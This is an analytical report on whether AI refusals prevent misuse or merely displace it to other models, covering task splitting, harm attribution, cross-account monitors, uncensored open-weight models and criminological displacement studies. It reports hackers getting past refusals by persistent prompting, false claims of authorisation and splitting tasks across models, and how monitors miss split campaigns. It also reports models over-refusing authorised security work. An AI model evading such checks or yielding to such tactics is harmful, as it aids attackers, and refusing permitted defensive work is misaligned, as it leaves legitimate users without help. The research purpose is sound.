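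The answer brings a would-be poisoner closer to his goal, but no closer than a web search would have. "Closer" therefore has to mean closer than he would have been without the model, and by that measure the answer gives him almost no harmful assistance.

Whether a model's assistance is harmful depends on what one particular person does with it, which is a separate question from whether the model should have refused. Anthropic treats a refusal as a policy towards everyone who might send the same message, and it wants Claude to decline some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

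When studying displacement, it makes more sense to count only help that people seek for a harmful purpose they already have. Suppose a programmer asks for a script that copies files to another server, uses it honestly for a year, then falls out with his employer and uses it to steal the customer list. The script helped him steal, but no sensible refusal would have prevented the theft. If help like this counted, almost any useful answer could become harmful assistance years later.

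The provider can't see the user's purpose. Anthropic's usage policy forbids tools for compromising systems at scale without authorisation, but permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. The same code can therefore be acceptable or forbidden depending on whether the user is authorised, a fact outside the conversation.

Finally, a fraudster might write the lie himself and get a model's help with everything else. This is still harmful assistance, because the definition doesn't require the model to supply the last step. If he gives up before sending anything, he has received harmful assistance but completed no harmful task. The number of cases of harmful assistance can therefore differ from the number of completed harmful tasks, and a provider that sees only the ordinary requests can't count either.

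### How much harm to attribute to each provider

In its constitution, Anthropic compares two locksmiths, one who breaks into a house and one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The one who breaks in is more culpable, but the student's burglary might never have happened without the class. Anthropic therefore lists counterfactual impact, direct causation and responsibility as separate considerations.

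The counterfactual approach asks what would have happened without a provider's help. Brown and colleagues use a version of it in their 2025 benchmark, which they call misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the guarded model's help − success rate with a weaker, unguarded model alone

This works well for one provider, but the results for several providers don't sum to their combined effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster succeeds 40 percent of the time with models from companies A and B together, 2 percent of the time with B's alone, and never with A's alone or with neither. Removing A lowers his success rate by 38 percentage points, and removing B lowers it by 40. These contributions total 78 points, although using both companies' models raises his success rate by only 40.

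The opposite error is also possible. If three companies would each supply the same missing piece, each can truthfully claim that its own refusal would have changed nothing, even though the fraudster needed one of them.

A proportional approach divides the harm into shares that add up to the total. The simplest way is to count answers, but this assigns 90 percent of the harm to a company that supplied nine easy answers out of ten, even if the tenth was the only one that was hard to get. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead sets each participant's share to the average amount they add across every order in which the participants could join.

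| Method | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 38 points | 40 points | 78 points |
| Shapley value | 19 points | 21 points | 40 points |

A adds nothing if it joins first and 38 points if it joins second, for an average of 19. B adds 2 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, for an average of 21. These averages add up to the correct total of 40. But the method is hard to defend as a measure of blame, because in the case of the three interchangeable companies it assigns each a third of the harm, including the two that the fraudster never contacted.

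The counterfactual answer is more useful for studying displacement because it describes what a refusal changes. If A refuses and the fraudster gets the same piece from C, A's refusal has moved the task without preventing it. But three companies that each have no effect alone could stop the task by refusing together, so the calculation should also be made for groups of providers. Proportional shares are better suited to dividing the cost of something like monitoring. A total for the whole ecosystem should count the task once, however many models contributed.

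Anthropic does not think Claude should help with a harmful task just because its help would make little difference. For example, it wants Claude to be hesitant about giving step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases even if the user could find them elsewhere.

### Defences that judge a sequence of requests

A provider can keep the most suspicious requests from each account and have a model judge them together. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 tests, the stronger of two judge models ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 71 percent of the time when given single requests, and 86 percent when given a user's history. Guessing would give 50 percent. The weaker judge improved only from 76 to 79 percent. False alarms rose considerably when harmful users also sent many harmless requests, as people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks would. The method also assumes that the provider can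 trace all of a person's requests to that person.

In 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar conversations across accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model, which judges whether they belong to one campaign. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66 percent of campaigns while refusing about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55 percent at the same rate of false alarms. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

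If a million conversations on a large platform included ten campaigns and the rates stayed the same, the monitor would catch six or seven of the campaigns and refuse about 14,700 harmless conversations, more than 2,000 for each campaign caught. Real performance might well be worse, since Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. They conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

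Sun and colleagues tested how much a defence could improve if it knew exactly which piece of a task each request supplied. The attackers used accounts that the provider could not link to one another, and other users asked for the same pieces for harmless reasons.

| How the defence adds up the pieces | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each account | 100% | 0% |
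| Across all users together | 0% | 22% |
| For each person who combines answers | 0% | 0% |

No provider has the information needed for the last row. Sun and colleagues also limited false alarms to 1 percent of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within those limits. Retries weakened even the policies that had looked good at first, because attackers learn from each block what gets through and the provider never learns whether the block was right. The tasks and traffic were artificial and all the tasks concerned cybersecurity, so the results don't show how often people split up harmful tasks this way.

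False alarms affect a small group of users. If one harmless request in a hundred resembles a piece of a harmful task, refusing 22 percent of those affects only 0.22 percent of all harmless requests. That looks tolerable in a company's statistics, but a security engineer who makes such requests all day would have more than a fifth of them refused.

These users already get many refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2 percent of the time. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.7 times as often as equivalent requests without them. The study covered ordinary refusals, but a monitor that accumulates suspicion from the same vocabulary would probably flag the same people repeatedly.

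Checking identities would help, because a provider that knows which accounts belong to one person can assess that person's requests together and leave everyone else's alone. Anthropic already lets security professionals apply for adjusted access through a verification programme. But verification takes away honest users' anonymity, and some people can't or won't prove who they are.

Sequence monitoring reduces users' privacy even without identity checks, because the provider has to keep conversations and compare them with those of other users. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using both automated systems and human review to enforce the company's rules, so a false alarm may lead an employee to read an innocent person's conversation. Customers whose contracts prevent the provider from keeping their requests would have to accept new terms or remain outside the monitoring.

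Even a provider that verified every user and kept every conversation would miss any part of a harmful task that someone got from another company, unless the companies shared warning signs.

### Whether misusers can split a task

A good objection to worrying about task splitting is that a person has to know what the parts of the task are, which of them look harmless and how the answers fit together. Someone who knows all that may already be able to do most of the work. Splitting would then be mainly a method for experts, who need the help least, and refusals would still stop many casual misusers.

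A person who doesn't know how to split up a harmful task can have some of the planning done by a weak model that rarely refuses. In one of Brown and colleagues' 2026 experiments, an open-weight model solved none of a set of hard security exercises on its own. When it directed a stronger model that saw only parts of each exercise, the two together solved 37 to 40 percent.

This only partly answers the objection. Researchers built the system that joined the two models, and a novice would need someone to share such a system. The exercises also had definite answers, and the system had a tool to check whether it had found them. Someone planning a real crime often has no such check, and one wrong piece can ruin the result without their noticing.

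Splitting can also make the help worse. In the 2025 benchmark, when a model was willing to answer a question directly, Brown and colleagues got fewer correct answers by splitting the question than by asking it outright. A misuser who splits a task because the model refuses the whole may therefore get less accurate help, even if it answers every piece.

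## Moving to less-guarded and open-weight models

If a model refuses a task even when the user splits it into pieces, the user can take it to a model that refuses less, such as a rival company's chatbot, an open-weight model with weak safeguards, or an uncensored model that answers almost anything. Researchers have counted the available uncensored models in several ways. They know much less about who uses them, and least about how many of those users came because another model had refused them.

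### The supply of uncensored models

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models deliberately altered to stop them refusing. It used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and counted 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. People had repackaged these 8,164 times, an average of about 2.4 times each, in compressed formats that fit on an ordinary computer.

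The copies make the supply hard to reduce, because the repackaged versions stay up under other accounts and on other sites if Hugging Face deletes an original. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, so a site could slow the spread of new ones by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, which made 11 percent of the copies, has since vanished from Hugging Face along with its models, but anyone who had already downloaded those models still has them.

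Production sped up in November 2025, after the release of a tool that reduced the work of altering a model to a single command. People published about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

Use of uncensored models began to rise well before production jumped. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications built on these models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025 and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models. This makes sense because a user needs only one uncensored model that is easy to install, and additional models add little after that. A single family of models powers 30 percent of the applications.

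10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The ambiguous group presumably contains a good deal of harmless software, since the whole collection includes general chatbots (37 percent), cybersecurity tools (16 percent) and programs that process documents (16 percent). The number of malicious applications also doesn't measure how much crime they enable, because an entry on GitHub may have thousands of users or none.

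### Why the counts differ

An earlier count, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), was more than three times as high, at 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. Testing each model would have taken too long, so the researchers started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and a set of training data with the refusals removed. They then looked for models built from any of these, which were probably uncensored too. They checked a random sample of 84 models from the resulting list, and all were uncensored. The true share of mistakes in the list is therefore probably below 3.5 percent, but the check doesn't measure how many uncensored models the method missed.

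Alger (2026) reports in Security Magazine that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered".

| Who counted | Models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals that somebody altered to stop them refusing |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Any model without proper safeguards, including copies, blends of several models and models that never had safeguards |
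| ThreatDown | 6,644 | Models whose publishers label them as uncensored or similar |

Counts of uncensored models depend most on the definition of "uncensored". A developer can publish a model before training it to refuse anything, and Lin and colleagues count such a model as uncensored even though nobody has removed anything from it. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is of this kind. 10a Labs excludes these models. Its total, including copies and blends as well as originals, is 12,182. The similarity to the earlier figure is largely a coincidence, since the two lists cover different periods and different kinds of model.

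### Why downloads do not measure misuse

People had downloaded Mistral-7B-v0.1 more than 19 million times when Lin and colleagues wrote, and ThreatDown's 6,644 models had over 22 million downloads in 30 days. These figures don't measure how many people wanted a model that never refuses.

A download count only records how often somebody fetched a file. A company that tests its software every night might fetch the same model 30 times a month, while a criminal who runs a service for thousands of customers needs to fetch it only once. Lin and colleagues mention Muah.AI, a web application that is built on uncensored models and reportedly has more than 14,000 active users. All of that use could come from a single download. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a common starting point for other models, and many of its downloads presumably came from programmers training it for ordinary purposes.

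On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. That is very few compared with 19 million downloads, but criminals can use a model without advertising it. Erotic role-play also dominates much of what the researchers found elsewhere. Some of it involves child abuse material and is criminal, but a good part of the demand for uncensored models may come from adults who want legal sexual fiction that the big chatbots won't write. These users have adapted to refusals, but they add little to harmful assistance.

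Examining models in operation gives more direct evidence of use. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. Over 293 days, they examined models that people were running with Ollama on computers reachable from the internet. They could read the system prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to behave, for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity.

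They therefore found signs of possible harm in just under 2 percent of all the models they observed, or in 7.5 percent if the hidden prompts resemble the visible ones. Either figure could be too low, because a careful criminal would not leave the computer running the model reachable from the internet, and a model with ordinary instructions can still write a scam email. The figures could also be too high, because "could enable" covers models that nobody used to hurt anyone.

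### How far behind the open models are

Displacement also depends on how capable the user's new model is. The International AI Safety Report puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. More recent accounts suggest the gap is small for some kinds of work. According to CBS News, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, says the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Developers choose comparisons that flatter their products, so Moonshot's claim to lead on that task is less credible than its admission that Kimi K3 trails overall. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, from July 2026, reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones.

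The lag between closed and open-weight models protects people only against misuse that has recently become possible. Suppose the lag is nine months. If closed models could first do a task two years ago, open-weight models have been able to do it for 15 months, and a user whom Claude refuses can get the same help elsewhere today. If closed models could first do the task three months ago, the user has to wait another six months. The refusal then delays the misuse, or prevents it if the user gives up or the victim fixes the weakness in the meantime.

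Much ordinary crime seems to belong in the first group. The research group OALABS examined a case in which one hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* offers the informed but untested opinion that he could now automate his work just as well with something like Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own computer. The commentary, which Lawfare also published, is more cautious about advanced attacks. It argues that criminals can't simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself, but that such models already speed up experts' work.

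Talk of a single gap also hides a difference between the best open-weight models and those that people can run at home. A model has to fit in a computer's memory, and its parameters alone need roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Ordinary models store each parameter in 16 bits, and compressed ones often use four. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which a laptop can provide. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which requires seven of the 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chips that data centres use.

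10a Labs found that 41 percent of the uncensored models in its collection have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Open-weight models may have nearly caught up, and anyone may be able to run one privately on a laptop, but the first claim is mostly about large models and the second is mostly about small ones. A small model is enough for a fraudster who wants a convincing email. Someone who needs help with difficult laboratory work would want a large model, which requires hardware that costs more than most casual misusers would spend.

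Instead of running an uncensored model on their own hardware, users can pay a company that hosts one. 10a Labs describes a company that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one such model (a token is a word or part of a word). Of the applications on GitHub, 110 mention Telegram, a messaging service where people can talk to an uncensored model without installing anything. Users give up some privacy this way, because their requests again go to somebody else's computer, and its owner could keep records.

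Uncensored models usually answer, but getting a useful result still takes skill. In a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, two of these models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, read prompts from hackers at every skill level and found that novices could produce working tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers.

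### Users who moved

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that criminals on these forums still valued the best closed models for quality but increasingly preferred uncensored open-weight ones, which they considered more predictable and more private. A session with a local model also can't be cut off by a provider halfway through a job. One forum user complained that censorship in GPT models gets stronger with each update and that the models had been "unusable for a long time now".

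If many criminals think like this, the second premise of the displacement argument holds and the third is only half true. They can easily switch to another model, but they know it is weaker. ReliaQuest concludes that safeguards are worth having even when they stop no one, because they lower the quality of the help criminals get.

ReliaQuest gives no numbers, though, and it sells protection against the people it describes. Its report says that the preference "appears to be shifting", while its June press release (ReliaQuest, 2026) says that it has shifted. A count by CrowdStrike, another security company, suggests otherwise. According to SecurityBrief, CrowdStrike's report on 2025 found that forum users mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more than any other model, or six and a half times as often. But a mention can be a complaint, like that of the man who called GPT models unusable. Neither source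 shows what forum members do outside the forums.

Logs are better evidence, and Cisco Talos obtained some that hackers had accidentally left exposed. One came from a Spanish-speaking hacker who had built an AI agent, a program that lets a model act by itself, to look for weaknesses in small applications that run inside Telegram. When the model he was using refused, he spent a long time trying to get it to comply, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an application's database, which contained details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

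This is the clearest example of displacement in the published cases. The hacker asked for help, was refused, switched to a weaker model, and got a result good enough to hurt people. In the table of invented platforms, a row for him alone would show one fewer harmful task on the first platform and one more elsewhere, a displacement share of 100 percent. He lost only the hours he had spent arguing. Cisco Talos doesn't suggest that the weaker model limited him, perhaps because the applications he attacked had basic flaws. One had a leftover development setting that let anyone log in without a password.

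### The operator who came back with a status report

OpenAI has published a seemingly similar case that is harder to classify. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the request already set out six elements, including negative comments about her, complaints about the cost of living and accusations of far-right views. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing for a while.

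At the end of October, the same user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi. The report covered five of the six elements and named the hashtags the team had used. OpenAI's investigators found one of those hashtags on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October onwards, next to cartoons that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

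OpenAI does not say what replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign, though press summaries of such cases tend to assume a rival model. The user claimed in another report that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but the claim concerned the teams' work in general, and OpenAI could not confirm it. One account that posted the cartoons had marked four of its five as made with AI, so somebody involved probably used an image generator. But the refused request was for a plan, and the user had already written most of one. The user also described an organisation with hundreds of staff, who could surely have finished it themselves.

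If they did, the misuse moved to another method rather than to another model. Total harmful assistance from AI would have fallen by one task, but the campaign that the refusal was supposed to hinder went ahead anyway. Even a complete count of harmful assistance across all AI models would then make the refusal look more effective than it was.

The campaign achieved very little. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, the most successful cartoon on Pixiv had 108, and the user said the platforms removed almost 200 of the team's accounts within days. Nothing suggests that the refusal caused this failure, and a better plan from ChatGPT might have made no difference. In another operation, OpenAI found that posts written in a single batch reached anywhere from 57 to 150,000 people, apparently depending on how many followers each account had.

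Someone who leaves a platform over one request may keep using it for everything else, as this user did by returning to ChatGPT for the paperwork. If the user had done the paperwork on a different account or written the report without help, OpenAI would have seen no activity after the refusal and had no reason to think that the campaign had happened.

### Users who stayed

The hackers in Talos's logs used "mostly closed AI models", according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, and most had not moved to uncensored ones. The sample is heavily skewed toward closed models because the logs came from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers who used only local models might have left no such logs, and those who hid their files properly would not appear in the sample either.

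This problem has less effect on the evidence about what people did after a refusal. Cisco Talos describes at least five people whom a model refused or challenged, and only the Spanish-speaking hacker is known to have changed models. A man building a tool to knock websites offline argued at length with his model, which kept objecting although it had already written the basic version. A bulk emailer got past his model's objections with a false claim about where the addresses had come from. A novice hunting for bugs kept insisting, and a Brazilian tester whose model turned down some requests continued with other requests. Five cases are far too few for a percentage, and the logs might not show a later move to a local model, but these hackers seem to have usually argued with the model rather than switched to another.

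Arguing with a refusal often worked. Talos found that it was often enough to say that the work was authorised. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in the OALABS case, the two closed tools flagged violations ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. The hacker therefore met a flag in fewer than 1 percent of sessions and had little to gain from a model that never refuses.

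This makes displacement harder to estimate from today's behaviour. If users stay because refusals are rare or easy to talk round, they have not yet had to choose between giving up and moving to another model. Firmer refusals would force that choice, and more users might move than present figures suggest.

Other users stay because the alternatives are inconvenient. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take considerable expertise and computing power. That reason applies more to the larger models than to the small ones, which a beginner can install. Walton's remark is also one analyst's impression, and ReliaQuest had formed nearly the opposite one a month earlier from the forums it studied. Both could be right if criminals recommend open models to each other but keep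 using the chatbot they already know.

Some users stay with a guarded model even when they have good reasons to switch. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, OpenAI (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. OpenAI doesn't serve China, so they had to disguise their location. ChatGPT also refused some of their requests, including requests for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. They could have avoided both problems by using a capable Chinese model. OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't, though a model that writes natural American English would obviously appeal to people posing as Americans.

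Users can also turn to another closed model. The Los Angeles Times article *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) describes hackers who stole 195 million identities from Mexican government systems. Claude refused at first but helped after they sent it more than 1,000 prompts. According to Gambit Security, the company that discovered the theft, the hackers turned to ChatGPT for data analysis and advice on moving through the network when they had problems with Claude. They kept using Claude as well. OpenAI says its models refused the attempts it identified, which may not be the same requests Gambit described.

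### Refusals, price or quality

In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had carried out attacks between May and August. They worked in Russian, Indonesian, Chinese and, in one case, a mix of Spanish and English. Each group had left its AI systems open on web servers, so the researchers could see which models it used. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some open-weight DeepSeek models.

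kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language summary, reports that the group working in Spanish and English attacked at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole patient records from at least one. The Chinese-speaking attacker reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service, which relayed the requests. The Indonesian attacker had limited skills and sometimes had to prod the model to continue, but still broke into several government sites.

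Using Claude and DeepSeek side by side looks like switching to DeepSeek when Claude refuses. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports several explanations from CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers. New models are expensive, so attackers match the model to the job to avoid paying for more than they need. They also exploit differences between models' safeguards, which vary even among models from the same company.

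In almost every case, the groups avoided the newest models. Meyers pointed out that honest customers do the same to save money. But older models may also have weaker safeguards, so the groups' preference doesn't show whether they wanted to save money or get fewer refusals. The newer models are better, but the groups evidently found the older ones good enough.

Stolen accounts could help show whether hackers choose older models to save money or to avoid refusals. Axios notes that some of the hackers in Talos's logs appeared to be using companies' compromised accounts, which they wouldn't have to pay for. If hackers with stolen accounts choose older models as often as hackers who pay, saving money can't be the main reason. If they choose the newest model instead, price probably explains much of why paying hackers use older ones. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, although a provider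 could make it with the accounts it has already banned.

The order of events would also help show why someone switched models. Someone avoiding refusals would likely send the second model a request that the first had turned down, as the Spanish-speaking hacker did, while someone saving money would likely send it easy work from the start, whether or not the first model would have done it. CrowdStrike had access to the attackers' systems and may be able to determine the order, but the published accounts don't describe it.

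How much misuse counts as displaced depends on why users chose the other model. Suppose a group runs 30 of its 100 monthly tasks on DeepSeek because it is cheap. Anthropic then tightens Claude's safeguards, and the group runs 40 on DeepSeek the next month. The safeguards displaced ten tasks, but a researcher who examined the group's server that month would find 40 and might attribute them all to refusals.

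Installing a second model and learning to use it takes effort. A group that has already done so to save money can move a refused task to that model almost at once. Cheap open-weight models may therefore speed up adaptation to refusals, even among people who adopted them for other reasons.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face was the best-known user to leave American models over refusals in 2026. CNA reported on 22 July that it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, after the leading American models refused to help analyse an attack on its servers.

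Hugging Face meets most of the conditions in the displacement argument. It still wanted the help and had access to another model that was good enough for the job. But its use wasn't harmful, so the case doesn't count toward the numerator or the denominator of the displacement share. A count of customers who switched to Chinese models after a refusal would still include it. GLM-5.2 was also rising in the usage rankings on developer platforms that summer. CNA attributes its popularity to programming ability and low cost, which suggests that most of its new users weren't switching because of refusals.

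Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers can use capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, said the safeguards were creating an opening for competitors but thought removing them was the wrong answer. He wanted companies to decide which users get which abilities instead of applying the same refusals to everyone.

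Olejnik's argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because a refusal barely hinders an attacker but may delay a defender by hours in an emergency. It is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because the attacker has no equally good alternative. Kothari's proposal would help in both cases if a provider can reliably identify the defenders.

OpenAI did something similar within days, admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for vetted security teams and saying that it was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. This fits the expectation that relaxing a safeguard brings some users back, although OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to help because its own agents had caused the break-in. Such programmes also create accounts that criminals want. When a member of a forum that ReliaQuest followed called these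 accounts the only stable option, several others asked how to get one.

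## How much misuse is displaced and how much is prevented

Criminologists have spent decades testing the claim that preventing crime in one place only moves it elsewhere, for example that burglars will work the next street if a council lights a dark one. AI companies now hear the same argument about refusals, and the criminologists' findings help to show when a refusal is likely to prevent misuse and when it only moves it.

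### Six ways for misuse to move

Criminologists distinguish displacement by place, time, method, target, offence and offender.

| What changes | Burglary | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The burglar works the next street | A user takes a refused request to another model |
| Time | He waits until the patrol has gone | A user keeps the request until a new jailbreak or open-weight model appears |
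| Method | He forces a window because the door has a new lock | A user rewords or splits the request, or does the job without AI |
| Target | He picks a house without an alarm | A scammer who can't get fluent German goes back to English-speaking victims |
| Offence | He takes up shoplifting | A user who can't get help with hacking runs romance scams |
| Offender | Another burglar takes over his area | A new seller replaces one whose accounts the provider banned |

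The last of these has already happened in the jailbreak market, where other sellers took over the name WormGPT after the original tool's creator shut it down.

The displacement share does not count people who go back to doing the job by hand, as the people behind the Takaichi campaign may have done. Displacement is also hard to measure when people switch to a different offence, because adding romance scams and break-ins together requires deciding how many of one equal one of the other.

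Harm can also decrease in places that a measure didn't cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and it happens partly because offenders don't know exactly where a crackdown ends. The same could plausibly happen with AI. A provider that bans a skilled jailbreaker may cut off a supply of prompts that also worked on rival models, and a fraudster who hears that one company passed a user's chats to the police may stop trusting all of them. If people then complete fewer harmful tasks elsewhere, the displacement share is negative.

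### Weighting by usefulness

The invented platform that tightened its safeguards went from 1,000 harmful tasks a month to 600. Suppose that people complete 300 of the missing 400 with other models, and that the weaker help makes each of those tasks 70 percent as effective. For example, a scam that would have caught ten victims catches seven. Then

displacement share = 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75

weighted share = (300 × 0.7) ÷ 400 = 0.525

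net fall = 400 − (300 × 0.7) = 190 tasks' worth of harm

Three quarters of the tasks moved, but the safeguard still prevented nearly half of the harm.

The 70 percent applies only to tasks that people completed. If the weaker help makes some people fail, their tasks are already missing from the 300, and lowering the weight because of them would count the same failures twice. The weight can also be higher than 1. At 1.4, the 300 tasks would do as much harm as 420 of the original tasks, and the safeguard would have slightly increased the total harm.

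Criminologists use a related measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, applies it to crime around rebuilt public housing in Milwaukee and Washington. The formula is

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the amount of crime in the target area, B the amount in the area where crime might move, and C the amount in a comparison area. The subscript 0 means before the measure and 1 means after. When crime falls in the target area, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates diffusion. At −1, displacement cancels the gain. (The weighting has nothing to do with usefulness. It comes from dividing everything by C.)

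The comparison area matters a great deal when misuse is growing anyway. Suppose all AI misuse grows by 10 percent. Harmful tasks on the platform fall from 1,000 to 660, tasks elsewhere rise from 3,000 to 3,630, and a kind of misuse that the new safeguard doesn't affect, which serves as the comparison area, rises from 10,000 to 11,000. A before-and-after comparison would divide the 630 extra tasks elsewhere by the 340 lost from the platform. The resulting share of 1.85 would make it look as if the safeguard had greatly increased total misuse. But growth alone would have taken the platform to 1,100 tasks and the others to 3,300, so the safeguard removed 440 tasks from the platform and moved 330 of them elsewhere. The quotient accounts for this growth and comes to (0.33 − 0.30) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.75.

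Cahill's results were mixed in Milwaukee and pointed to diffusion in Washington. She warns that the quotient only describes what happened, and its inventors meant it to detect displacement, not to measure its absolute size. The quotient also relies on geography. Cahill looked for displaced crime in rings of 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each site, but ChatGPT has no equivalent surrounding area because every other chatbot is equally easy to reach.

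### Evidence from outside AI

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder or riskier to commit without trying to reform the people who commit it. Refusals are this kind of prevention. Across 574 observations of possible side effects, the review found displacement in 26 percent and diffusion, where crime also fell outside the target of the measure, in 27 percent. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction at the target.

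The 26 percent figure measures how often researchers saw signs that crime had moved, not how much of it moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and that most couldn't compare displacement with the gains. Researchers would probably have missed a burglar who switched to card fraud.

Later reviews looked at other measures and larger areas. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that the police operations they studied were more likely to lead to diffusion of benefits than to displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot and also finds that displacement is uncommon. These averages may not carry over to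 AI, because a chatbot user can change models in seconds, while a burglar who changes neighbourhoods has to learn the new one.

Cases in which people had a ready substitute are closer to a refused user's situation. Household gas in Britain once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and suppliers gradually replaced it with less toxic gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that gas accounted for more than 40 percent of the 5,714 suicides in England and Wales in 1963. By 1975 it accounted for almost none, and the total had fallen to 3,693.

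Gas suicides therefore fell by roughly 2,300 and all suicides by about 2,000. Even if every additional death by another method was a substitution, these deaths offset only 10 to 15 percent of the fall in gas suicides. Suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain the fall.

Substitution was nearly complete for the painkiller OxyContin. In August 2010 its manufacturer introduced a version that was harder to abuse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and climbed faster in places where heroin had been easier to get. They estimate that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

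That is a displacement share of about 1 measured in deaths, but the share measured in users could have been much lower. If heroin killed its users at twice the rate OxyContin did, the number of deaths would have stayed the same even if only half of the people who gave up OxyContin had switched.

Reddit's bans had mixed results. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied two hateful communities that Reddit closed in 2015. More of their members left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. That is a gain on Reddit, but the study doesn't show what the members who left did elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two other communities that moved to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one, a forum for Donald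 Trump supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

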